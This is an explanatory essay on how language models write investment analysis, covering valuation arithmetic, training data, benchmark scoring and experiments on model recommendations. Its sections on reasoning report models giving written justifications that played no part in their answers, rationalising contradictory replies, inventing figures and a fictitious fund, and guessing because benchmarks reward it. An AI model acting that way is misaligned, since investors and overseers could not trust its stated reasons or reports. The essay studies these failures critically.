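# Fluent language-model output in financial analysis: when it imitates analysis, and what that costs investors

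## What financial analysis involves, and how a language model writes about it

Financial analysis means estimating what an investment is worth and how risky it is. An analyst reads a company's accounts, forecasts the cash it will produce, compares the resulting value with the market price, and writes up a case for buying, holding or selling. Language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, can write the same kind of case in seconds. Fund managers, brokers' analysts and private investors increasingly rely on such output, according to *InvestPhilBench* (2026), a test of how well models know the methods of famous investors.

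The worry is that a model can write a persuasive investment case without doing the work that would justify it. The case may contain a thesis, some ratios and a price target, but its conclusion may not be based on any of them. People wrote this kind of imitated analysis long before chatbots did, and it's hard to recognise without knowing what genuine analysis requires.

### One valuation, worked through

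Fundamental analysis estimates what a security is worth from the cash, debts, earnings and prospects of its issuer. The smallest complete example values a share from its dividends, the cash that a company pays out to its shareholders. Suppose a company will pay 2 dollars per share next year, and the dividend will then grow by 3% a year for ever. Suppose also that investors want 8% a year for holding something this risky (the required return). A dollar that arrives in a year is then worth 1/1.08 dollars today, so the first dividend is worth 1.85 dollars now. The second, 2.06 dollars in two years' time, is worth 1.77 dollars, and each later one is worth about 4.6% less than the one before. The endless series has a finite sum:

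$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{next dividend}}{\text{required return} - \text{growth}} = \frac{2}{0.08 - 0.03} = 40 \text{ dollars}$$

With growth of 5%, the same formula gives 2/(0.08 − 0.05) = 66.67 dollars, so two more percentage points of growth raise the value by two thirds. At 7% the value is 200 dollars, and at 8% the formula divides by zero. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Aswath Damodaran, who teaches valuation at New York University, therefore caps the growth rate. No company can outgrow its economy forever, and he uses the interest rate on safe government debt as the upper limit. He also caps the rate because he feels the urge to adjust numbers until they produce the result he wants, and this growth rate affects the result more than any other number.

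Now put some prose next to the figure:

> The company has a trusted brand, loyal customers and disciplined management. Demand for its products keeps growing, and its reliable, rising dividend makes it an attractive holding for patient investors.

Everything that paragraph says about the brand and the managers could be true whether the share is worth 40 dollars or 66.67 dollars. At a price of 50 dollars, a buyer overpays by a quarter if growth is 3% and gets a 25% discount if it is 5%, but the paragraph gives no reason to expect 5% rather than 3%. By the same formula, a price of 50 dollars corresponds to growth of 4%, so any argument for buying has to give a reason to expect more than that. Admiring the business doesn't settle whether growth will be that high. Damodaran called one highly priced firm "a great company, but at the wrong price," as quoted in *You Won't Pick the Next Amazon* from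 the newsletter excessreturnspod.

In real cases, much smaller differences can change the conclusion. In *The Dividend Discount Model*, Damodaran values Con Ed, the New York utility, at the end of 2000. The company had paid dividends of 2.18 dollars per share over the past year. With 3% growth and a required return of 8.3%, the share was worth 42.37 dollars, against a market price of 38.60. The market price corresponded to growth of 2.51%, so the share looked like a bargain only because Damodaran assumed growth about half a percentage point higher. He then checked the 3% against the accounts. Con Ed kept about 31% of its earnings and earned 10% on its shareholders' capital, which supports growth of 3.08%. An imitation of analysis can skip this check without the reader noticing. Even after making it, Damodaran reminds students that the market may be right and the analyst wrong, or that both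 may be wrong.

Stories have a place in financial analysis. Damodaran teaches that something which changes neither a company's cash flows nor its risk cannot change its value, so a story with any substance should alter an input. In his account of the chip designer Nvidia, for instance, the market for AI chips grows from $80 billion in 2024 to $500 billion in 2034, while Nvidia's share falls from 80% to 60%. This implies that Nvidia will sell about $300 billion of AI chips in 2034. Someone who disagrees can say which figure they think is wrong, which they couldn't do if the story were only that "Nvidia will remain dominant".

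Damodaran said in a talk that people are more receptive to stories than to numbers, and that storytellers whom nobody checks end up in "fantasyland", according to a 2014 report by the CFA Institute, the professional body for investment analysts. Numbers can mislead too, since an analyst can pick the price first and then choose a growth rate to justify it.

In *The AI Bogeyman is coming*, Damodaran describes a fraudulent Instagram post with an AI-generated video that copied his face, voice and turns of phrase. The video discussed Nvidia and Palantir, two companies he had talked about, and called Palantir "overhyped" but never gave a value for the company. He remarks that the scammers could have put a plausible Palantir story through his public spreadsheet and attached the result. That would have made a better fake, but it would still have been imitated analysis if they had chosen the conclusion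 first.

### Measuring how an investment did

Most evidence about models and investing comes as returns, and the terms are easy to mix up.

An index is a list of securities with a rule for combining their prices into one number. If Spain's IBEX 35, which follows 35 companies, goes from 10,000 to 11,000, it has returned 10% before dividends. Investors can get roughly that return from an index fund, which seeks to track an index's returns (US Securities and Exchange Commission, *Investor Bulletin*, 2018), so the index is a fair benchmark for a stock picker. If the picker's portfolio returns 14% while the index returns 10%, the excess return is 4 percentage points.

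Some of those 4 points may be compensation for taking more risk. Beta measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, and alpha is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's known risks and style would have earned. In an example from the fund company Fidelity, a portfolio with a beta of 1.2 is expected to return 12% when the index returns 10%, so a return of 14% includes 2 points of alpha. Fuller calculations also account for the interest on safe savings and for the portfolio's style. The CFA Institute cautions that alpha over a short period may be chance, and that alpha against the wrong index means little, as when a fund full of small companies compares itself with the large ones in the S&P 500.

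*Large Language Models and Stock Investing* (Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk, 2026), a study of four chatbots by two staff members of Spain's securities regulator, uses the symbol for alpha to mean plain excess return, with no adjustment for beta. It also reports the information ratio, which is the average excess return divided by its standard deviation, a measure of how much that return varies. If a portfolio beats its index by 1% a month on average, and the standard deviation of that excess return is 2%, its monthly information ratio is 0.5. Over ten months this is weak evidence of skill, because 0.5 times the square root of ten is about 1.6, and statisticians usually look for about 2.

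Momentum is the tendency of recent winners to keep rising, or a style of investing that buys them. A share that gained 30% in six months while its index gained 5% has strong momentum. Jegadeesh and Titman found in *Returns to Buying Winners and Selling Losers* (1993) that buying past winners and selling past losers earned significant profits when the positions were held for three to twelve months, though part of the first year's gain disappeared over the next two years.

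Sentiment is how favourably people talk about a security. If 80 of 100 posts about a share are enthusiastic, sentiment is high, even if the company's profits are falling. Economists often use the term more narrowly. *Investor Sentiment in the Stock Market* (Baker and Wurgler, 2007) defines it as a belief about future cash flows and risks that the facts at hand do not justify.

An honest analyst may use momentum and sentiment. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's scoring scheme gives 15% of the weight to price signals such as momentum, and another 15% to news sentiment and analysts' opinions. But a write-up is misleading if it attributes a recommendation to the balance sheet when the recommendation was based on sentiment about the share.

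### Where the model's text comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. After the words "The shares look", it might give "attractive" a probability of 30% and "expensive" 10%. It selects a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one. This procedure doesn't require the model to value the shares before it writes "attractive", but the model can do so. Recent models write long stretches of working before they answer, and they can easily apply the dividend formula. A reader can't tell from the finished paragraph whether the recommendation depended on any such working.

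The probabilities come from the training text, most of which comes from the web and includes a lot of opinion and marketing. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned web collection of 200 billion tokens by topic and format. Finance and business made up 7.5% of it, behind only entertainment and politics. Personal blogs made up 22.9%, product pages 11.5%, news articles 9.0%, comment sections and forums 8.3%, and academic writing 2.7%. These format shares describe the whole collection, but topic and format were close to independent, so the finance pages probably have a broadly similar mix. *DoTA-RAG* (2025) found a larger share of news articles, 17.4%, in a 15-million-document sample of another web collection, FineWeb. Personal blogs made up 15.6% of that sample and product pages 14.9%, and finance and business was the largest topic at 9.1%.

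Cleaning web text changes its mix of content. When Wettig and colleagues applied a popular filter that selects for educational value, the share of finance and business fell to 3.7% and that of product pages to 4.1%. Other filters remove pages with too many figures. *FLUX* (2026), a recipe for preparing web text, rejects a page if less than 80% of its words are alphabetic or if digits make up more than 15% of its characters. These rules are sensible ways to remove junk, but they would probably also remove a page that is mostly a balance sheet while keeping the commentary on it.

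Developers can add company filings and other financial documents to the training data from separate collections. But even for the specialist model in *BloombergGPT* (2023), the financial data company Bloomberg took 42% of the training text from websites with financially relevant content and 5% from news. The proportions for today's chatbots are largely unknown. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives providers a common form for describing their training data. By mid-2026, the blogger Kieran Maynard had counted summaries on that form for eleven models from seven providers, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none from Anthropic, Mistral or xAI. A provider's summary for one model doesn't cover its next model. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker of these summaries, lists OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra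 among the models for which none had been found.

*InvestPhilBench* points out that a "Buffett-style" analysis of a takeover target is useful only if the model has learned the order in which Warren Buffett makes decisions. Knowing his general reputation is not enough, though that is surely easier to pick up from blogs and news.

After the first round of training, developers have people compare two answers to the same request, then train the model to give answers like the preferred one more often. This produces the familiar chatbot manner, which is direct, orderly and polite, usually with a caution at the end. A rater can tell at once whether a stock recommendation reads well, but has to wait months to learn whether the stock beat its index. Developers also train models on problems with answers that a computer can check, especially in mathematics and programming, and this has made the models'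 calculations far more dependable.

Web search and code tools can prevent some of a model's errors. A model's training text stops at its training cutoff, so on its own it doesn't know this morning's share price. The main chatbots gained web search between late 2024 and early 2025, and a model can now read retrieved pages along with the question before it answers. This grounding helps only if the page is the right one. In one of the cases that Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk collected, a chatbot asked about Amadeus IT Group used the accounts of a different company, Amadeus Fire AG. Code tools let the model write a short program, which a computer runs exactly. This prevents arithmetic slips, but the program doesn't check whether its inputs are right. Given 5% growth, it will return 66.67 dollars even if the model had no source for the 5%.

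### Three different requests

How much any of this matters depends on what the user asks for.

Asking for a stock pick is the most demanding request. In the simplest prompt that Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk tried, the user tells the chatbot to act as a financial manager, asks which IBEX 35 shares will beat the market over the next month, and requests a score between 0 and 1 for every company. The model chooses the factors and formulas. A good answer needs current data, a sound method, and a reason to think that the market has the price wrong. Nobody can check the picks against returns on the day, and a month later the return on a single pick can't distinguish skill from luck, so Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk judged the reasoning separately from the returns. They warn of a "fluency trap", in which readers miss mistakes because the explanation is coherent even when the numbers under it are wrong.

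General money advice differs from financial analysis in that little of it requires anyone to outguess the market. Good answers are widely available to questions such as whether to pay off a credit card before investing, how much cash a household should keep, and what an index fund does. A person who owes 1,000 dollars at 20% interest and holds 1,000 dollars in savings at 4% loses 160 dollars a year by keeping both, whatever share prices do. The risk is that advice can be correct in general but wrong for the person who follows it. A chatbot may lack information about the user's country, tax position, job security or dependants, and a rule in its training data may have changed since.

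Users have the best chance of catching an error when they ask a chatbot to analyze a document. If it reports that a company's debt rose by 12%, they can check the figure in the annual report. Some mistakes are still hard to spot. Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk saw a chatbot read only a small portion of an attachment on one occasion and the full document on an equivalent request. Annual and half-yearly reports also typically appear one to two months after the period they cover, and even a faithful summary of one doesn't show whether the share is cheap.

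A single prompt can combine these requests. In another of Crisóstomo and Mykhalyuk's tests, the user uploads a company's official filings and asks for a detailed analysis, then for a score that predicts how the share will perform over the next month. The user can check the analysis line by line against the filings, but the filings can't confirm the score, which is a stock pick.

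## Why fluent investment writing need not come from analysis

A chatbot that reads a company's filings and then scores its share may have worked the score out from them, or it may have drawn on what people usually write about the company. Developers first train a model to continue text plausibly, and people write far more about popular companies than about obscure ones. Much of that writing is favourable. In *Is there good investment advice on r/wallstreetbets?*, an Oxford thesis, Wildi (2024) read 3,650 research posts from that Reddit forum, and 77% of them expected the share to rise. So when a user asks for a good share, a well-liked company is a likely answer, followed by the reasons people usually give for liking it. The model can produce both the name and the reasons without valuing the company.

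### What repetition teaches a model

There is some mathematics behind the idea that models learn what the text repeats. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, turn a language model into a judge of statements. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above a cut-off, and it faces an even mix of valid statements and random errors. They prove that

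$$\text{rate of false output} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{judge's error rate} \;-\; \frac{\text{number of valid statements}}{\text{number of false ones}} \;-\; \delta$$

δ measures how badly the model's probabilities match the training text, and it should be small after the first round of training. The fraction is also small when there are many possible wrong answers, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. So wherever the judge can't distinguish true from false, the model has to produce falsehoods, even if its training text had no errors.

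A language model can learn spelling because it follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues show that a model invents answers at a rate at least roughly equal to the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a newly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because the training text repeats it many times.

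Thousands of pages may say that a chipmaker leads its market, while a small manufacturer's lease payments may appear in only one filing. A language model can write equally smooth sentences about both, even though it may have had far less text from which to learn about the lease payments. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, Claude's answer described an invented investment fund that trades on the New York Stock Exchange.

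Later training and web search remove many such errors. The theorem is also about facts, so it takes separate evidence to show that what is often mentioned is also often recommended. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, Not Your View*, found that most of the models they tested preferred large companies, as the argument predicts. But most also preferred contrarian strategies, which bet against recent price moves, and a model that simply copied the crowd wouldn't do that.

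### The average investor

FT Alphaville, the Financial Times's markets blog, made the strong version of the argument in May 2026. According to *Claude, make me rich*, generative AI finds averages, so a chatbot that has to bet on shares will behave like the average market participant. It "has no edge, durable or otherwise, because the average investor has no edge". The post adds that the models learned from everything published by an industry that depends on the idea that clever people can beat the odds.

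That's a good argument against expecting a chatbot to beat the market, but it probably doesn't explain why models lost about a third of their money in two weeks in the contest the post discussed. Investors together own the whole market, so before costs the average dollar earns the market's return. A faithful synthesis of all investors would therefore do about as well as an index fund, and the models probably did a good deal worse than that. Excessive trading, which the post also mentions, would be a better explanation.

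The models made very different decisions on identical instructions, and the post also treats this inconsistency as a human trait. But a model that averaged all the investors' opinions would keep giving the same answer. Its answers would be erratic if it instead picked one investor's opinion at random each time.

Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, has data that look more like blending. Zhang collected daily calls from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US-listed shares, mostly technology companies, from February to November 2026. On the occasions when all three gave a Buy or a Sell on the same share, they all said Buy 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% of the time after the market had fallen. Three voters who make independent mistakes can correct one another. With a correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth

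$$n = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho}$$

independent voters, and Zhang's measured ρ of 0.96 gives 1.03. The majority was right 59.9% of the time, against 64.9% for independent voters of the same accuracy. So asking two more chatbots added almost nothing. This doesn't show that the models copied popular opinion, since three competent analysts might also like the same 24 shares. It does mean that agreement between chatbots is poor evidence that any of them did the work.

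### Why a model guesses instead of declining

Repeating popular opinion would do less harm if models indicated when they had nothing better to offer. Developers usually choose between versions of a model by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. In an earlier preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten prominent tests they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know".

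Ranking models by accuracy alone can favor a model that makes more errors. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly all the questions and got more than three quarters of them wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple remedy on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, in which the model answers twice and declines if the two answers conflict. Errors fell for all four models, but so did accuracy, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the remedy.

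One proposal is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3 points. That is positive only when p is above 75%, so a less confident model should decline to answer.

Later training on human ratings can also encourage fluent writing that doesn't come from analysis. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

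*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues' account names two causes, missing knowledge and the reward for guessing, but doesn't separate them by experiment. This gap matters for investors because web search can supply a missing debt figure but not next month's return, which nobody knows. For a stock pick, the reward for guessing therefore remains however good search becomes.

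### Reasons written after the answer

Many models write out their working before they answer, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. Sometimes it records how the model reached its answer, but at other times the answer is already fixed before the working begins. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a pre-committed answer.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, settle on an answer before their written working shows it. They trained a small program, called a probe, to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity partway through its working. They also asked another model whether the unfinished working had reached an answer yet. On general-knowledge questions, which mostly need recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the start, while the model kept writing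 as if it had not decided. On hard graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy started near chance and rose as the working went on.

The measure of the mismatch compares how fast the probe and the reader of the text gain accuracy, and a value near zero means that they advance together. For DeepSeek-R1 it was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the hard ones. For GPT-OSS the values were 0.435 and 0.227, a smaller difference. The experiment did not include questions about shares. By analogy, though, "Is this famous company a good investment?" looks like a recall question, and deriving a value from three years of accounts looks like a hard one. The same model could therefore give reasons that played no part in its answer to the first question, even if it used its written reasoning to work out the valuation.

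Models can also change their written reasons to fit an answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of reversed questions, such as whether X is south of Y and whether Y is south of X. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned correctly from the hemispheres that the Ajay River in India is not south of a salt flat in Argentina. When asked the reverse, it often said no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. In other pairs, a model cited different release dates for the same film.

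The share of pairs with such systematic contradictions ranged from 13.49% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. These are older models, and the low figures show that the fault is not inherent in the technology. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that a change in wording may lead a model to recall different facts and so reach a different answer, with no conclusion fixed in advance. They think rationalisation is more likely, partly because probes detected some of the bias before the reasoning began.

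Researchers disagree about how much to conclude from this. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a model's answer, though still useful for communication and monitoring. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that written reasoning can be faithful without naming everything that influenced the answer. That seems right, and it also applies to human analysts, whose notes leave out a great deal. But an investor needs to know whether the stated reasons were the main ones behind the recommendation, and reasoning that is faithful in this sense may give only true but minor ones.

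### Models that do carry out the valuation

A model could skip the analysis, as described above, but it may not always do so. There is good evidence that models can learn methods as well as phrases.

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated which of 5 million training documents had most influenced two models' answers. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger. For simple mathematics problems, it almost never did. Instead, the influential documents often showed how to solve that kind of problem, with formulas or code, and the same documents helped when the numbers changed. If this carries over to finance, one good page on the dividend formula would help a model to value any company that pays a steady dividend.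 However, the study covered only slopes, short sums and linear equations. The dividend formula also needs a growth rate, which is a judgement about the particular company.

Code tools can do the calculations that caused 38.8% of the basic system's errors in *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Financial Document Question Answering* (2026), but tools alone don't guarantee better analysis. *FinTradeBench* (2026) compared models that could call calculation tools with models that received ready-made financial indicators. Overall, the tools gave worse results for six of the seven models and about the same results for the seventh, although they helped with questions about trading signals. Giving models the relevant evidence helped every time. The models included Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are well behind current ones, but choosing the right inputs is a separate skill from calculating with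 them.

The best evidence on whole valuations is *One Analyst Is Not Ground Truth* (Lu, Li and colleagues, July 2026). Lu and colleagues gave 24 models three years of a company's accounts, a Python interpreter and no internet access. Each model had to build an eleven-sheet valuation with working formulas, write a short investment memo, and give a source for every key assumption. A program checked the mechanics, such as whether the balance sheet balanced. Another model graded much of the judgement, and Lu and colleagues compared some assumptions with the range of values in 1,001 spreadsheets by practising analysts.

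| Who built the valuation | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Senior analysts (average) | 88.3 |
| Junior analysts (average) | 66.0 |
| Claude Fable 5, the best model | 53.4 |
| Finance students (average) | 43.2 |

So a chatbot can do more than imitate analysis. Claude Fable 5 built valuations from raw accounts better than the average finance student. But every model was better at building the spreadsheet than at choosing the inputs. The median gap was 26 points, compared with 3.6 for senior analysts. This weakness matters because changing the assumed growth rate by half a percentage point was enough to make Con Ed look like a bargain.

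Disagreeing with an expert doesn't prove that a model has failed, either. Lu and colleagues compared pairs of professional valuations of the same company. In the 14 comparisons where both analysts had used the same year's accounts, their values per share always differed by more than 10%.

### Whether forum posts contain information

Another reply is that models do repeat what people say online, but that these comments have some value. The forum r/wallstreetbets is a hard test of this claim, since its members like risky bets and crude jokes. Some also publish long research posts labelled "due diligence".

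Studies differ on whether the posts predict returns. Wildi analysed 202,681 posts from April 2012 to June 2021 and found that enthusiasm mostly followed large price moves and did not predict later returns, except for a few "meme" stocks such as GameStop, whose prices the members' own buying moved. Due diligence posts were also generally unrelated to later returns, and in 2021 the relation was negative. Earlier research that Wildi reviews found that due diligence posts from 2018 to 2020 did predict returns over the next month. The effect vanished in 2021, when the GameStop affair brought in millions of new members.

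*Democratisation of retail trading* (2024) reports a better record. It took 1.6 million posts from January 2018 to March 2022, kept the 222,301 that looked ahead rather than reacting to news or joking, and extracted buy signals for companies in the S&P 500. Their average returns were competitive with those of recommendations from the best of the 20 largest investment banks. The sample explains some of the difference from Wildi, because limiting it to large companies excludes most of the forum's wildest favourites. The study also used the index's membership at the end of the period, which favours companies that had grown into it. This bias raises the measured returns of both the banks' and the forum's picks, so it weakens the claim that either made good money more than it weakens the comparison between them.

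Seeking Alpha, a website for investors' articles, provides firmer evidence. A 2014 analysis that Wildi describes found that articles on the site predicted both returns and earnings surprises, meaning profits above or below what analysts expected. Readers who buy because of an article can push up a share price for a while, but they can't raise the company's profits, so some of the writers probably knew something about the companies.

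Most of such text would still be out of date by the time anyone used a model trained on it. Even in the good years, the forum's due diligence posts predicted only the next month, and a training cutoff is often more than a month old. A chatbot with web search can read today's posts, but it has to separate the useful ones from the rest, as the researchers did with labels, filters and many hours of reading.

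### Why profit alone cannot settle the matter

The profit from a chatbot's pick doesn't reliably show whether sound analysis produced it, because a pick can make money without sound analysis or lose money despite it.

In an efficient market, prices already reflect all available information, so an analyst who values a company correctly arrives at about the market price and earns nothing extra. An investor who buys the same share because everyone talks about it also pays a fair price and does equally well before costs. If markets were perfectly efficient, imitated analysis would harm investors mainly through trading fees and the added risk of holding shares in too few companies. Real markets are probably less efficient, and popular shares can do well for a time as new buyers push up the price. This is one reason to be wary of good results from portfolios that track media attention.

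Luck can also make a chatbot look skilled. If 64 chatbots each had an even chance of beating the index in any given month, on average one of them would beat it every month for the first six months.

Zhang's records show how much a result can depend on the scoring method. In calm markets, the unanimous Buys were right 8.6 percentage points more often than the shares rose in general, before any adjustment for risk. Zhang also tested a rule that buys on a combination of the three models' calls and sells when DeepSeek says Sell. Scored one call at a time, the rule has a beta of 0.69, which looks cautious. Scored as a portfolio of actual dollars, it has a beta of 1.63 and an alpha of 51% a year against the Nasdaq-100 index, only just significant by the usual standard. Most of the gain came from the chip companies Micron and AMD, and Zhang had developed the rule on the same data. An advertiser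 could truthfully quote the 51%, but a buyer would learn very little from it about the quality of the models' reasoning.

### Four checks

Fluent prose and profitable results are not enough to show that a model has done analysis, so the evidence has to come from tests that analysis should pass and imitation should usually fail.

1. The conclusion should change when relevant facts change. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models consistent with themselves, describes a strict version, which alters the very facts that the written reasoning called decisive and sees whether the answer follows. If expected growth for the share with the 2-dollar dividend falls from 5% to 3%, a recommendation to buy at 50 dollars should disappear. A smaller change might leave the recommendation alone, but the estimated value should still move.

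2. The conclusion should stay put when irrelevant facts change. Warmer adjectives around the same accounts shouldn't raise the score, and neither should listing a company first instead of second. The company's name is a harder case. Changing it should make no difference if the supplied facts are complete, but a real name can also bring in true information that they leave out.

3. A reader should be able to reproduce the conclusion from the stated figures. Anyone who puts Damodaran's inputs for Con Ed into the dividend formula gets his value. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) describes a related test that rebuilds the input from the stated reasons, and cites research which found that models' written explanations mostly don't contain enough to yield the models' own answers. An analyst who chose the price first and the growth rate afterwards would pass this check, so it can't stand alone.

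4. The method should hold up on events the model could not have known. A model may remember what a share did before its training cutoff, and one with web search can look up anything that has already happened. Fair predictions therefore have to be on record before the outcome exists, and there have to be enough of them, over rising and falling markets, to make luck an unlikely explanation.

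## Experiments on models: does the recommendation follow the evidence?

A researcher can find out what a recommendation depends on by changing one thing in the prompt and asking again. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, the amount of text about a company and the mood of an unrelated picture often changed models' recommendations, while clear differences in the evidence sometimes had little effect. Some of these failures are less clear-cut than they appear in the papers, and newer models avoid some of them.

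### Two companies with the same share of good news

Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, gave people and models 36 short statements about two unnamed companies and asked whose stock to buy. One company had 16 good statements and 8 bad ones, and the other had 8 good and 4 bad, so two thirds of the statements about each company were good. Mai and colleagues call them the larger and the smaller company, although the prompt doesn't specify which is bigger.

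The 99 people in the comparison chose the smaller company 40% of the time. Mai and colleagues also collected about 100 answers from each of nine models, which chose it 31% of the time on average. GPT-5 chose the smaller company in 9% of its answers, GPT-4o in 21%, GPT-5.2 in 43% and Google's small Gemma 2 model in 66%.

Because the proportions are equal, Mai and colleagues take 50% as the neutral figure. They count anything significantly lower as a sign that the model has found a pattern that isn't there. But this baseline is questionable. Suppose an investor starts with no idea what share of a company's news tends to be good, so that every share from zero to 100% is equally likely. After g good reports and b bad ones, the best estimate of that share is

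$$\frac{g + 1}{g + b + 2}$$

This gives 17/26 = 0.654 for the larger company and 9/14 = 0.643 for the smaller. A slight preference for the larger company is defensible, and its estimate is more certain because it has more reports. Since the question forces a choice, an investor who applied this rule consistently would pick the larger company every time. By that standard GPT-5, at 9%, did better than GPT-5.2.

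Two control experiments help show what the models were responding to. The smaller company always has 8 good reports and 4 bad ones. In one control, the larger company has the same record. In the other, it has 14 good and 8 bad, which lowers its estimate to 15/24 = 0.625, below the smaller company's. Mai and colleagues ran these controls on four models, not including GPT-5. The table gives the percentage of answers that chose the smaller company.

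| Model | Larger company has 8 good, 4 bad | 16 good, 8 bad | 14 good, 8 bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 21% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 43% | 43% | 41% |
| Llama 3 8B | 64% | 48% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 46% | 30% | 40% |

In the last column, three of the four models still mostly chose the larger company, although the smaller one had the better record. Their choice may be reasonable, because the lead is very narrow and there are few reports. There is only about a 55% chance that the smaller company's true share of good news is higher, and a cautious investor might still prefer the company with more coverage.

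The first two percentage columns are more informative because only the amount of coverage changes between them, while the proportions stay the same. When the larger company's coverage doubled, the smaller company's figure fell by 22 percentage points with GPT-4o and by 16 points with both Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Llama 3 favoured the smaller company to begin with, which is the only reason its 48% in the main experiment looks neutral. The extra coverage had no effect on GPT-5.2.

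GPT-5.2 didn't respond much to the quality of the news either. In another test, one company had 7 good reports and 6 bad ones, while the other had 8 good and 4 bad. GPT-5.2 chose the company with the worse record 36% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 44% of the time.

Counting reports is a crude way to judge a company because some matter more than others. In the prompt that Mai and colleagues print, one of the smaller company's bad reports is that its core business is ailing with no remedy in sight. Another is only that the yield curve (the pattern of interest rates on short and long loans) remains flat. An analyst would weigh such reports by importance, and this may explain part of the preference for the larger company. GPT-5 was not tested with a control that had equal coverage, so this explanation can't be ruled out.

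In its written reasons, Llama 3 often listed a company's good points as though a longer list meant a better company. A small model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 often wrote like a professional investor. In the example Mai and colleagues give, it wrote that Company B had strong price-to-earnings ratios and returns on invested capital, which are terms from fundamental analysis, but none of the 36 statements gives either figure.

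In another of their tasks, the same models did follow the evidence. In one story, the owners of three rival construction firms stay at the same guesthouse shortly before all three raise their prices. The reader, who owns stock in one of the firms, rates from 1 to 7 how likely it is that the visits had something to do with the resulting gains. Across this story and one about a lost promotion, GPT-5.2's average rating was 6.24 and people's was 4.34. Mai and colleagues treat 4, "uncertain", as the neutral answer, but a meeting between rivals before they raise prices is good reason to suspect a cartel. When the stories contained evidence against a connection, such as that the firms had set their prices before the visits, GPT-5.2's average fell to 2.55. With direct evidence of a connection, it rose to 6.98.

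### Cheerful pictures and risky choices

A model can also read the evidence correctly and then recommend something else. Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, tested this with a simple investment game in which there is a right answer. In each round, the model chooses between a bond that always pays 3 dollars and a stock that either pays 10 dollars or loses 10. A good stock pays off 75% of the time and a bad one 25%. The model isn't told which kind it has, but it sees the stock's result after every round, whichever asset it chose. On average, a good stock earns 5 dollars a round and a bad one loses 5. If p is the probability that the model has a good stock, the expected payoff in dollars is

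$$5p - 5\,(1 - p) = 10p - 5$$

The stock therefore beats the bond on average only if p is above 80%. Starting from even odds, p rises to 75% after one winning round and 90% after two, so the stock becomes the better choice only after the second win.

Before each choice, Zheng showed the model a picture and asked what memories it brought to mind. The 691 pictures ranged from joyful scenes to disasters, and volunteers had rated how positive each one was. Zheng told the model that the picture had nothing to do with the investment. Eight OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, each played 100 games of six rounds, for 4,800 choices in all.

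The models chose the stock less than 40% of the time after the bleakest pictures and about 52% of the time after the most cheerful ones. After allowing for earlier results, earlier choices and the model's confidence, Zheng found that each step towards cheerfulness on a ten-group scale of the pictures added 1.68 percentage points to the rate at which the models chose the stock. Zheng multiplies this by ten to report an effect of 16.8 points, but the bottom and top groups are only nine steps apart, so about 15 points would be fairer. The models' stated values of p changed by only 0.03 points per step and stayed close to the correct values.

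This separation matters because asking for the model's forecast wouldn't reveal the problem. A careful user might ask how likely the stock is to be good, get an answer that is about right, and trust the recommendation more, even though it still depends partly on the picture. Training the model to forecast better would also help little, since its forecasts were already good. A user who knows the payoffs can avoid the fault by taking only the probability from the model and choosing between the stock and the bond themselves. At 75%, the stock's expected payoff is 2.50 dollars, so the bond is better.

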